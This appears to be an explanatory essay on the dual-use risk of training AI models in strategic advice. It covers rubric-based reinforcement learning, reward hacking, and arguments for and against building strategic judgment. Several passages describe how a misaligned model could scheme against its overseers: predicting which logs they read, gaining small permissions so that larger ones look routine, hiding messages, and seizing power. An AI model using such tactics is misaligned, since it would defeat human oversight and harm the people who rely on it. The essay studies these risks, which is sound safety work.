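# The dual-use risk of training AI to give skilled strategic advice

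## How a model is trained to advise, and why the skill could be misused

Strategic advice is guidance on how to reach a goal when other people's choices, uncertainty and long delays all affect the result. Ministers, executives and negotiators have long sought it from other people, and they now also ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes models that already support decisions in corporate management, public policy, healthcare and finance. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six commercial models on real bills from the Romanian Senate and compared their reasoning with the bills' official memoranda.

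Developers can train models to give better strategic advice. The skill is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or bad ends. A model that can predict a rival's next move and work out how to win over a wavering ally is useful to both a health ministry and a fraudster. The model might also use that judgment to get around the people supervising it. Researchers disagree about whether developers should train the skill deliberately, hold it back, or train it with an emphasis on caution. Much of the dispute depends on how the training works, because a model learns what its training rewards, and trainers can seldom reward good strategy directly.

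### Why good strategy is hard to teach

Rosenzweig (2013), in *What Makes Strategic Decisions Different*, sorts decisions by how much the decision-maker can influence the outcome and whether success means doing better than someone else. A shopper choosing jam cannot improve the jam and competes with nobody. A candidate for office can shape the result over months of campaigning, and only one candidate wins. Rosenzweig calls decisions like the candidate's strategic. The management paper *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* instead stresses that a strategic decision depends on other decisions made at the same time, on what other actors decide, and on what comes before and after. Strategic competence is the ability to judge such situations and choose plans well in them, for oneself or for someone else.

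People find it hard to learn strategic decision-making by practice because the feedback is slow and ambiguous. *Making Better Decisions over Time*, an article in the management magazine strategy+business, compares it with shooting basketball free throws. A camera system called Noah announces the angle of each shot as soon as the player releases the ball, so the player gets feedback several times a minute. One high school coach credited the system with raising his team's success rate from 58 to 74 percent. A company that opens a foreign subsidiary, however, may wait years to see the results, and even then its managers may be unable to tell whether they chose well or benefited from a strong economy.

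In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) name two conditions for skilled intuitive judgment. The environment must offer valid cues, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn them. Long-range political forecasting lacks valid cues, and in the research they cite, experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. They describe a physician who tested hunches about which patients would develop typhoid by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and confirmed the hunches. An adviser who always urges early compromise has a milder form of the same problem, since nobody finds out what holding firm would have won. Kahneman and Klein consider poker and bridge learnable despite the luck and the opponents, because better play produces better results over many hands.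 Rivalry and chance therefore do not make strategy unteachable by themselves, but high-level strategy is hard to learn because it offers few chances to practice and its results are hard to interpret.

A lack of reliable feedback also makes it hard to train models in strategy. In mathematics, a program can compare a model's answer with the known one, and in coding it can run tests, as often as the trainers like. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, note that current training depends heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks nobody can check by experiment or proof. They use the term "conceptual reasoning" for work on such questions, which depends on argument. According to the essay *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, high-level strategy is similar because reality gives little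 or no feedback and trainers must rely on human evaluation. Low- and mid-level strategy, it says, is likely to be easier to train.

Tests from 2026 fit that account. The *June 2026 progress report* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers the agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside AI companies. Where progress was easy to verify, those agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the role of a chief executive who must divide resources while four senior colleagues, each with private information, give conflicting advice. Across 13 scenarios, all five leading models produced well-formed plans, but they differed sharply in strategic calibration, the hardest part of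 the test.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the higher-scoring kinds more likely. When no program can check the answer, developers can write a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, and have a grader, usually another model, score each answer against it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish this kind of rubric, which is specific to a particular prompt, from a constitution, which applies the same principles to every prompt.

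Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the procedure on medical and science questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each prompt, a strong model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted items. The model in training then writes 16 answers to the prompt. A judge model checks them against the rubric, and the verdicts on each answer are combined into one score. An algorithm then adjusts the model in training so that answers like the higher-scoring ones become more probable. The process repeats with the next batch of prompts.

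The conversion to one number can take several forms. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, give this one:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Faults have negative weights, so an answer loses points for each one the judge finds. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so an answer with every listed merit and no listed fault scores 1. If the rubric's only criterion is "matches the correct answer", the formula gives the ordinary reward for mathematics.

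Other developers score faults differently. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them as merits ("avoids misinformation") and divide the total by the sum of all the weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) keeps the penalties but raises any negative total to zero. It also has the judge assess each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one point does not affect the next.

A score of 0.7 means little alone, since some prompts are easier than others. The algorithm that both Zhang and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues use, group relative policy optimisation, therefore compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

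$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. (In practice, the denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) A positive advantage makes the answer's wording more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, but a cap limits how much a single update can change the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. The algorithm therefore does not identify which sentence earned a given point.

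The method works at least in medicine. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the best version in *Rubrics as Rewards* scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall rating made without a rubric. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of adding up points as in the formula above. In a further test, rubrics written from reference answers led to a score of 35.9 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for rubrics written without them. This difference matters for strategy because statecraft has far fewer answers that practitioners endorse than medicine does, so a rubric for political advice mostly reflects its writer's opinion of good advice.

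### An invented example

Suppose a minister asks a model how to get a contested reform through parliament. The case, the rubric and the answers below are invented. The model produces four answers, and the judge marks each one 1 or 0 on every criterion in the rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Tailored answer | Cautious answer | Deceptive answer | Thin answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees opponents' replies | +3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
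| Fits the case to each decision-maker | +2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers reversible steps | +2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a fallback | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends deception | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 6/8 | 6/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| Advantage | | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The tailored answer works out what each faction leader cares about and supplies an argument for each leader. The cautious answer proposes a two-region pilot that parliament can cancel. A model would become a different kind of adviser depending on which style it leaned towards. The positive weights add up to 8, and both answers score 6/8. The group's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so both get an advantage of +1 and training reinforces them equally. Which style becomes more common then depends on things outside the score, such as how often the model already produced each. If all four answers had scored 6/8,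 every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

Adding up points is known to produce ties of this sort. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) notes that different patterns of verdicts can reach the same total and so earn the same reward. Something similar happened with a real advice rubric in *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test built on 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some of these the model advises a person, and in others it acts by itself. Experts wrote the criteria and weighted them from −3 to +3. For 30 of the dilemmas, other experts wrote high-quality reasoning for each of two opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is desirable in a test of moral reasoning because the test avoids taking sides, but in training it means that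 something other than the rubric determines which of the two conclusions the model favors.

The penalty for deception lowers an answer's score but does not rule deception out. An answer with all four merits that also recommended deception would score 4/8, well above the honest but thin answer, and in a weak enough group it would have a positive advantage. The penalty also applies only when the judge notices the deception. Had the judge missed it in the table, the deceptive answer would have tied for first place, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* expects reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways that defeat their purpose, to be a major challenge for this kind of training. Because every token in an answer shares the same advantage, the update also reinforces ideas that no criterion mentions. If the tailored answer suggests holding the vote while a leading opponent is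 abroad, the model becomes a little more likely to suggest that again.

### Three distinctions

The minister's rubric scores the advice itself, but a trainer could instead score its results. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), one model plays the prosecutor and another the juror in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor's reward is the increase in the juror's belief in guilt, plus a small term for correct format. This is an outcome reward, which scores a result regardless of how it was achieved, and training on it amplified misaligned tactics such as fabrication. (Zhang and colleagues use "outcome reward" more loosely, for any score that covers a whole response, including a rubric score.) An outcome reward for the minister's adviser might count how many simulated legislators change sides. A lie that won a vote would then get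 the same reward as an honest argument that did. The rubric penalizes the lie but doesn't measure whether the reform would pass.

A model's capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, can also differ from its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by sampling the same model with the question alone and again with the rubric included. The model meets some criteria only when it can see the rubric. It was already able to meet them but didn't tend to, and further training can change that. Cooper and colleagues make a similar separation in DTBench, a decision theory test with 407 questions that measure how well a model reasons and 130 that measure its attitudes. Only the reasoning questions count towards their index, so a high score doesn't show what the model favours. In the minister's case, the −4 makes the model less inclined to recommend deception.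 It probably does little to make the model worse at deceiving, and the +3 for foreseeing opponents' replies rewards the model for working out how those opponents might deceive the minister.

Persuasion is harder to separate from manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a person rather than by giving them good reasons. Showing the finance minister accurate costings, and a rural member the true effect on her district, is a fair way to tailor a case to each of them. Approaching a colleague in the week of a bereavement because he will be too tired to argue is also tailoring, but it exploits him. A judge who looks only for tailoring would give both approaches the same two points. Models can get better at changing minds by fair means. The case studies in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) suggest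 that models trained to shift a listener's belief learned to anticipate counterarguments and to use weak evidence more carefully. Listeners' own impressions are a poor guide to whether an adviser is using fair means. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated the more sycophantic advisers, who agreed with them more readily, as less manipulative, whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

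Some cases are unclear even when all the facts are known. Rosenzweig considers knowing when to bluff one of a strategist's skills. A minister can hide her fallback plan from the opposition without lying, and the judge has to decide whether advice to hide it should get the −4.

### Two routes to harm

A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could use strategic competence for itself. It would then treat its overseers as opponents, predicting which logs they read, which access requests they consider routine and what would make them look more closely. It might scheme, hiding its aims while working towards them, or seek power, acquiring resources, influence or freedom from oversight beyond what its task allows. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* favours building the skill but concedes that better strategy could help models take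 over if they are not aligned. The weaknesses that METR found are relevant here because poor strategic judgment and poor modelling of adversaries hamper a covert agent as much as they hamper an adviser. To cause harm this way, a model needs not only the skill but also such aims, and it must be able to use what it learned while advising others when it acts for itself.

The model can also do harm while working as intended, if the person it advises has a harmful goal. An adviser tries to advance the goal of a principal, the person or body it serves, and none of the five criteria in the minister's rubric covers whether the reform deserves to pass. A minister who wanted to postpone an election could receive arguments just as well fitted to their audience, as good a forecast of the opposition's moves and as sound a fallback, with nothing deceptive in any of them. Making the model perfectly faithful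 to its users would prevent harm from the model's own aims, but not this kind of harm. How much harm follows depends on uplift, the ability a user gains beyond what books, paid consultants or a model without the training would have given them. A head of government who already employs strategists may gain little from a better model, while a small group that could never have hired a strategist may gain a good deal.

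## The case for training strategic judgment deliberately

People who want developers to train strategic judgment accept that a misaligned model or a malicious user could exploit it. They still favour the training because governments and AI companies face hard decisions about AI itself, and good advice might prevent some catastrophic mistakes. The decision they discuss most is whether to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable systems, which then do the same. Progress could become too fast for anyone to check whether each new system is safe.

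### Models that would advise a pause

Wei Dai made one version of the case in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026). Dai suggests that a model with enough strategic competence might see that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous because the model is not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to manage the consequences. It could then help people arrange a worldwide pause by persuading them, advising them or doing some of the work. Others have proposed that models should refuse to do research on more capable AI, but Dai prefers that they work with people rather than refuse on their own.

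Dai had earlier hoped to make models better at philosophy, so that aligned models could guide people through the whole transition to advanced AI. That may prove too hard. Strategy looks more tractable to Dai because trainers have a clearer idea of what to aim for.

The proposal is meant for people who are fairly confident that near-human-level models will be aligned but worry about later problems, such as aligning a superintelligence. Dai warns that if those models are misaligned, the effort could backfire and help them take over. A developer could not tell whether a model is aligned by asking if it recommends a pause. A misaligned model might sincerely recommend one, since a more capable successor might not share its aims.

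A further difficulty is that many people already think it unwise to build superintelligence now, but they haven't stopped it because they cannot coordinate the rest of the world. A model that agreed with them would face the same obstacle. Reaching their conclusion also doesn't seem to require much strategic skill. A model could notice that experts disagree sharply about whether alignment is on track and infer that slowing down would be prudent. Special training would matter more for designing an agreement that rivals would keep, which is harder.

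In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber suggests how AI advisers might overcome the coordination problem. He supposes that people trust their advisers, that the advisers deserve it because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true, and that they share enough of those methods for different advisers, and the people who consult them, to trust one another's reasoning. If runaway self-improvement is dangerous, the advisers would then warn everyone against it, and everyone would know that everyone else had received the same warning. Goldhaber imagines that this common knowledge would rapidly shift public opinion across the world. He also imagines rival governments receiving the same strategic advice, including on hardware and institutions that would let each government verify what the others were doing. He opposes building the advisers to favour any particular policy,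 because people would then have no reason to trust them.

How far shared advice would help depends on what the rivals stand to gain by racing. Take an invented case in which two countries each choose whether to pause or race. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, and a country that pauses alone gets 0. Suppose a country that races alone gets 3. If $p$ is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

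$$4p > 3p + 2(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above two-thirds. Shared advisers could bring about a pause here by giving each government good reason to expect the other to hold back. Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner expects lasting military dominance. Racing then yields $5p + 2(1-p)$, which is more than $4p$ whatever the value of $p$. Both governments could understand the situation perfectly and still race. They would need inspections and penalties that changed the payoffs, which advisers might help to design but could not impose.

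Goldhaber also assumes that the advisers' answers will be good, though he acknowledges that validating them may be too hard. Many groups will say that their AI is truthful, and users may be unable to tell which of them are right. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated sycophantic advisers as less manipulative, which shows how easily people can trust the wrong adviser. Goldhaber also worries that trustworthy advisers may take much longer to build than merely clever ones.

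### Errors that nobody wanted to make

Better advice prevents a disaster only if the people in charge would have acted differently with better information. Lukas Finnveden thinks they often would, and in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) he attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors". Hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, but many underestimate the chance that it will. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of takeover would fall by more than half if they had well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. Poor judgment can also perpetuate itself, because people who reason badly have trouble recognising which methods would help them reason better.

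Finnveden wants developers to raise a model's ability to persuade people of true things relative to its ability to persuade them of anything at all. A model like this advising a minister would be more persuasive with accurate costings than with false ones. Forethought also wants models to become better at understanding and predicting the world relative to building new technology. Understanding here covers forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building covers coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. Builders usually get quicker feedback and can rely more on precise mathematical models, so methods that improve one kind of work may help less with the other. Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that a shift towards understanding would be good, because new technologies can cause accidents or help people make weapons.

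But geopolitical strategy counts as understanding, and it is among the skills that would most help a model or a faction gain power. A shift from building to understanding could therefore reduce the danger from new weapons but increase the danger from clever planning. Much then depends on what developers can use a model's knowledge for compared with what the model can use it for itself, a comparison Finnveden also makes. To tip that balance toward developers, Forethought recommends research into supervising models on work that people cannot easily check. It also proposes experiments in which a red team, a group playing the attacker, makes AI forecasters as subtly misleading as it can. If the people receiving the forecasts don't notice, developers should assume that a scheming model could mislead them too.

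Political and self-serving pressures also contribute to some errors that look unforced. These pressures distort people's beliefs today, as Forethought notes, and will not go away by themselves. An executive whose company profits from racing could find reasons to ignore even an excellent forecast. Finnveden's partial answer is to get people to invest in better methods early, while they still expect those methods to confirm what they believe. Even then, the gains might be brief, since larger models or better-funded commercial work could soon overtake a specialised project.

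### Judgment in a model that runs the research

Finnveden and Goldhaber mostly picture people making the decisions with AI advice. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider a company that has handed most decisions to its AIs. These AIs do nearly all the work of developing and aligning their successors, and manage outside dangers such as rival AI projects. They must decide when to make models more capable and when to work on safety instead. An AI that was excellent at programming but bad at making such decisions could, without meaning any harm, go ahead too soon and build a successor that nobody could control.

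Redwood Research therefore wants any AI that takes on this role to have a particular mix of strengths. Besides general ability and skill at AI research, the AI must handle messy conceptual problems, anticipate safety issues and make good strategic choices in uncertain areas with poor feedback. It also needs "wisdom", which here means forming sound beliefs even when events seldom show whether they were right. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest top human experts as a reasonable standard. They think the judgment of many thoughtful safety researchers would probably be good enough, although those researchers disagree about a great deal.

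The company could let the AIs improve some of their own skills after the handover, but they would already need strategic judgment to decide which skills to improve and how to do so safely. Redwood Research acknowledges that people could keep making the strategic decisions for a time, though progress would be slower. A company that can accept the delay has less need to train strategic judgment right away.

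Under ordinary commercial incentives, strategic judgment may lag behind coding, which is easier to check. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen give further reasons in a draft plan for a responsible AI company, summarised in the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. Models readily produce text that resembles good philosophy but isn't, and many of the outcomes that matter for safety lie far in the future. Greenblatt expects safety research to speed up less than AI research in general. He estimates that it will go about three times faster on average over a period in which AI's multiplier on the labour going into general AI research rises from 3 to 15. One version of his estimate raises the general multiplier to the power of 0.6, which turns 15 into about 5.

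Trainers could close the gap with tasks whose answers they can check but the model cannot. They might give a model only the knowledge available in 2005, have it propose strategies for dealing with AI, and see which proposals make sense in hindsight. They might have it design a rocket without any tests, then check whether the rocket flies. Redwood Research also suggests forecasting and games in which the player is very unsure how the world works. The hope is that skill at such tasks will transfer to questions that nobody can check. The draft plan acknowledges that this is capabilities research and could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and it says developers should pursue it only with care.

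Redwood Research's case for the capability profile mostly assumes that the company has already dealt with scheming by other means. So it explains why an aligned AI would need good judgment, but does not settle whether a company should train that skill into a model that might be scheming. Redwood Research also doubts that companies would welcome good judgment. An honest AI might tell employees that their company was behaving recklessly, which gives the company a reason to train the honesty out. Some leaders might prefer a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 percent risk of AI takeover, to a 20 percent chance of building it with no risk. Advice to slow down would not persuade them, and Dai's proposal has the same problem.

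### Getting the same judgment from a smaller model

A model with better judgment would presumably scheme better as well. One argument, which starts from the same picture of a company handing work over to AIs, tries to show that training the skill could reduce the danger from scheming all the same. It applies to a fairly responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company's models have passed its tests for serious misalignment, but they might be hiding something. The argument has six steps:

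1. A reckless competitor, or some other outside danger, leaves the company a few months for conceptual work that would take people decades. On one rough guess, the company has three months for 25 to 125 years of work, or 100 to 500 times more than fits.
2. AIs with human-level conceptual reasoning could work that fast, since they might think 50 times faster than people and run in very large numbers. AIs with noticeably worse reasoning could not, because nobody knows how to split conceptual work into pieces simple enough for them.
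3. People could not check the work at that rate. Checking it is roughly as hard as doing it, so careful oversight might permit a tenfold speed-up but not a hundredfold one. The company would have to let the AIs proceed largely unchecked.
4. Proceeding unchecked is safe only if the AIs are not scheming. More capable models are better at scheming undetected and probably more likely to scheme, so the company should use the least capable model that can do the job.
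5. Conceptual skill is likely to be what holds a model back from doing the job. If the company trains that skill directly, a less capable model will do.
6. Some of the added skill will help the model to scheme, but not all of it. Scheming also takes other abilities, such as reasoning without leaving a readable trace and hiding messages inside ordinary text.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. Let $G$ be a model's general capability and $b$ the boost that special training gives its conceptual skill, which becomes $G + b$. A share $t$ of the boost also helps the model scheme, so its scheming ability is $G + tb$. Suppose the company needs a conceptual skill of 80 and the boost is worth 20 points.

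| Case | General capability | Conceptual skill | Scheming ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Boost, smaller model, a quarter carries over | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| Boost, smaller model, all of it carries over | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Boost, same size of model, a quarter carries over | 80 | 100 | 85 |

If a quarter of the boost carries over to scheming, the company can stop at a general capability of 60 and get a model whose scheming ability is 65 instead of 80. If every ten points of general capability take a month to reach, the company also gains two months for testing. But if it trains a model as large as before, the model has more conceptual skill than the job requires and slightly more ability to scheme. If the company uses only a share $k$ of the boost to stop earlier, scheming ability changes by $(t-k)b$, so it falls only when $k$ is larger than $t$.

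People who find the argument broadly right still see many ways for it to fail. A company that simply races, or that trains until a fixed date whatever its models can do, has a $k$ of zero. A company that never hands the work over to its models gets little from the boost, because how fast people can check the work still limits progress. Its models would still have the added scheming ability. A company's leaders might themselves want to seize power, and could then use the extra strategic skill and switch off the safeguards. Publishing the training materials or benchmarks could also help a rival catch up, shortening the lead the plan depends on.

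Other assumptions concern the world outside the company. If the work would take 10 times the time available, rather than 100 times or more, careful oversight may be enough without an unchecked handover. Larger models might scheme less, for instance because they could learn from fewer, better-designed training tasks. An early handover that goes wrong is worse than a late one because it rules out whatever might have happened in the meantime, such as an agreement between governments or the failure of the rival project.

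The size of $t$ is the most doubtful part of the argument, because it is inferred from what scheming seems to require and has not been measured. The weaknesses that METR found in AI companies' agents could support either a lower or a higher value. Weak stealth would still hamper a model that had received the boost, which suggests that $t$ is well below 1. But the weaknesses also include strategic judgment and modelling adversaries, which training in strategic advice would improve, so $t$ might be higher for that training than for training in philosophy.

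Better reasoning could also change what a model tries to do. A model may have aims that conflict with its developers' aims but not notice the conflict, because it does not think coherently about its own goals. Training in conceptual reasoning might lead it to notice. The smaller model in the table would then be less able to scheme than the larger one, but perhaps more likely to try.

### Measuring conceptual reasoning

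A company following this plan would need to know whether its training had improved the model's conceptual skill in particular or only its general capability. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues at Redwood Research and Anthropic introduced in August 2026, measures conceptual skill with three benchmarks. LMCA, which tests how well models judge arguments, makes up 60 percent of the index. ACCoRD, a test of consistency, and DTBench, the decision theory test, make up 20 percent each.

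The LMCA dataset contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rate each argument on how central, strong, correct and clear it is, among other things, and then overall. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) describes an example from an earlier version. The text presents a moral conclusion as following from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Anthropic's model Opus 4 rated its strength at 0.9. The experts gave almost full marks to a different objection, that the hidden "ought" is in the claim that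 all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts disagree somewhat, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model should not consider "A and B" more probable than A alone. The researchers used models to generate nearly 14,000 such checks and kept the 567 that they approved by hand. Random guessing gets 40 percent of DTBench's scored questions right, according to Epoch AI.

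The highest realistic score on the index is about 91, given ceilings of about 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two components. Anthropic's Opus 5 had the top score in August 2026, at 73.6, give or take 2.1. The best models' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. DTBench had little room left for improvement, since Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 98 percent of its questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected progress on LMCA to start levelling off in about a year.

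The steady rise is some evidence against the claim that this skill will lag without special effort. Cooper and colleagues had already found in 2025 that scores on the earlier dataset tracked models' general capabilities well. But Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other benchmarks and not on the index. Conceptual skill can therefore differ somewhat between models of similar general ability, as the early-handoff argument requires. These comparisons don't show whether deliberate training could widen the difference, or how much of any gain would carry over to scheming.

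The index is also a rather indirect measure of strategic judgment. None of its benchmarks has a model negotiate or plan against a rival over months. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA, so a high score partly means agreeing with her. As a check, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and the human raters generally agreed with one another much more than with models.

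Cooper and colleagues want the skills that help reduce AI risk to improve faster than high-risk capabilities, but they do not discuss whether conceptual reasoning might be a high-risk capability. DTBench gives some reason to think it might be, because its questions are about situations where someone can predict a model's behaviour or where a model deals with near-copies of itself. Aligned models could use such reasoning to avoid destructive conflicts, but copies of a misaligned model might use it to coordinate without exchanging messages. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* warns that AIs have more to gain from hiding and waiting when they can act as one.

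## The case for holding the skill back

People who would hold strategic training back often agree that good advice about AI would be valuable, but they doubt that developers can teach a model to give it without also teaching the model to outmanoeuvre people, including its supervisors. Some add that strategic skill may be one of the few things a misaligned model still lacks.

### The same skills in good plans and bad ones

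*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, by a writer who posts as benwr, describes the skills that strategic action in the real world currently requires. An agent must predict individuals and groups, use social skills such as persuasion, delegation and coalition building, and plan and gather resources over years while adjusting to events. World-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills, and benwr is especially afraid of projects to build AI versions of such people.

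Good advice to the minister in the earlier example draws on most of that list. The table below divides an invented plan for the reform into parts and shows how the ability each part requires could also help a model evade its overseers or a faction take over a government.

| Ability | In the minister's reform | In a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing opponents' replies | Predicts which amendments the opposition will propose | Predicts which actions will prompt an investigation |
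| Reading individuals | Learns what each faction leader cares about | Learns who will approve an unusual request |
| Building a coalition | Wins over a wavering party before the vote | Gathers people who will defend the plotters |
| Ordering the moves | Runs a pilot so that later steps meet less resistance | Gains small permissions that make larger ones look routine |
| Finding weak points | Spots the clause a court might strike down | Spots the check that nobody carries out |
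| Keeping a fallback | Has a second bill ready | Has another route ready in case of discovery |

The two uses differ in their target and in who knows about the plan, but the reasoning is nearly the same. Developers therefore can't remove the harmful uses by deleting a topic from the training data, and a model that lacked even one of the six abilities would give the minister worse advice. Penalising deception, as the minister's rubric did, doesn't remove any of them.

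Defenders can use the same abilities. A company's security team could ask a strategic adviser which checks nobody does, and fix those gaps before a hostile model finds them. In the comments on benwr's essay, one reader suggested that people with AI help might stay ahead of rogue agents. benwr accepts the possibility but doesn't count on it, because AI systems could use most of the tools that strengthen people. Defenders also need the time and authority to fix the weak points they find.

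An agent's power also depends on its resources, not just its skill. By benwr's definition, an agent is strategically superhuman only if, in its actual circumstances, it acts more effectively than the best groups of people. A brilliant planner confined to a laptop, with no money, would not qualify. Developers who train the skill can still limit the model's resources, though a good strategist is also better at acquiring them.

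### Whether strategy is the last thing missing

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) urges people to build software capable of sophisticated strategic analysis and judgment. One reader objected that strategic ability might be the last step in developing an AI powerful enough to take over the world, so building such software could bring that danger closer. The reader preferred more passive systems that would still have enough authority to replace academia as the main judge of what is known.

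A weakness in strategy may be harder to get around than other weaknesses. In benwr's example, an AI that can't solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a person to solve it. An AI with poor strategy could hire consultants, but it would have to tell them enough of its plan for their advice to be useful. benwr doesn't expect AI to threaten humanity's survival before agents reach human level at strategic action, but thinks it probably will soon after that.

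How much the training adds to the risk depends on what else the model lacks. Suppose a takeover requires a score of at least 75 out of 100 in each of hacking, stealth and strategy, and a model scores 90, 80 and 40. Raising its strategy score to 80 would meet the last requirement. If its stealth score were also 40, the same training would still leave a takeover out of reach. The weaknesses METR found included stealth as well as strategy, which looks more like the second case. A developer who relies on weak stealth to prevent a takeover would have to keep checking that the model's stealth hasn't improved.

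Gooen thinks the objection is too simple. Models will probably get better at different parts of strategy over a long period, with modest effects at first. A firm with a 10 percent better strategist might improve its effectiveness by perhaps 5 percent a year. Many of the gains people expect from great strategy could instead come from narrow training in fields such as coding. Good forecasts also have surprisingly little influence because the organisations that could use them often ignore them.

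That last point limits what an adviser can do through its clients, for good or ill, but not what a misaligned model can do for itself, because such a model needs nobody's approval to use its own forecasts. Gradual improvement is more reassuring because developers could study a partly developed skill before it became dangerous, as long as the model did not hide how good it was.

Readers of *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* took Dai's own warning about misaligned models further. One agreed that a good outcome requires strategic competence but thought that it also "accelerates risk". This reader feared that a moderately misaligned model, somewhat more capable than people, might work out how to make its self-improved successors do what it wanted. Another expected that when models refuse to improve themselves before solving alignment, the refusal will mostly succeed only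 if they have taken over. They would have to take over before they were overwhelmingly superior, and might not be able to show much mercy. If that is right, a model that reaches the judgment Dai hopes for, that building a successor is too dangerous, could have a reason to seize control.

But holding back may not keep the skill out of models for long. The reader who worried about accelerated risk expects strategic competence to improve anyway, because current work is already heading that way. Goldhaber expects it to improve largely in step with general capability. A developer who declines to train the skill may therefore only delay it. The delay is valuable if the developer uses it to improve oversight. But if the early-handoff argument is right, the developer may need a larger and more dangerous model to get the same judgment.

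### Why power is useful for most goals

A model also needs a reason to use its skill against people. The usual explanation for how it would get one is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A model working to cure a disease and a model working to win an election would both do better with more money and information, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off. A model that is better at planning should identify such aims more often.

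Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- **Goal realization:** power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for many goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** many would be likely to seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

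Fears of an AI takeover depend on the claim that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree ("catastrophic goal pursuit"). This is far harder to establish than the claim that power would help them achieve their goals ("goal realization"). Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

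#### What the theorems prove

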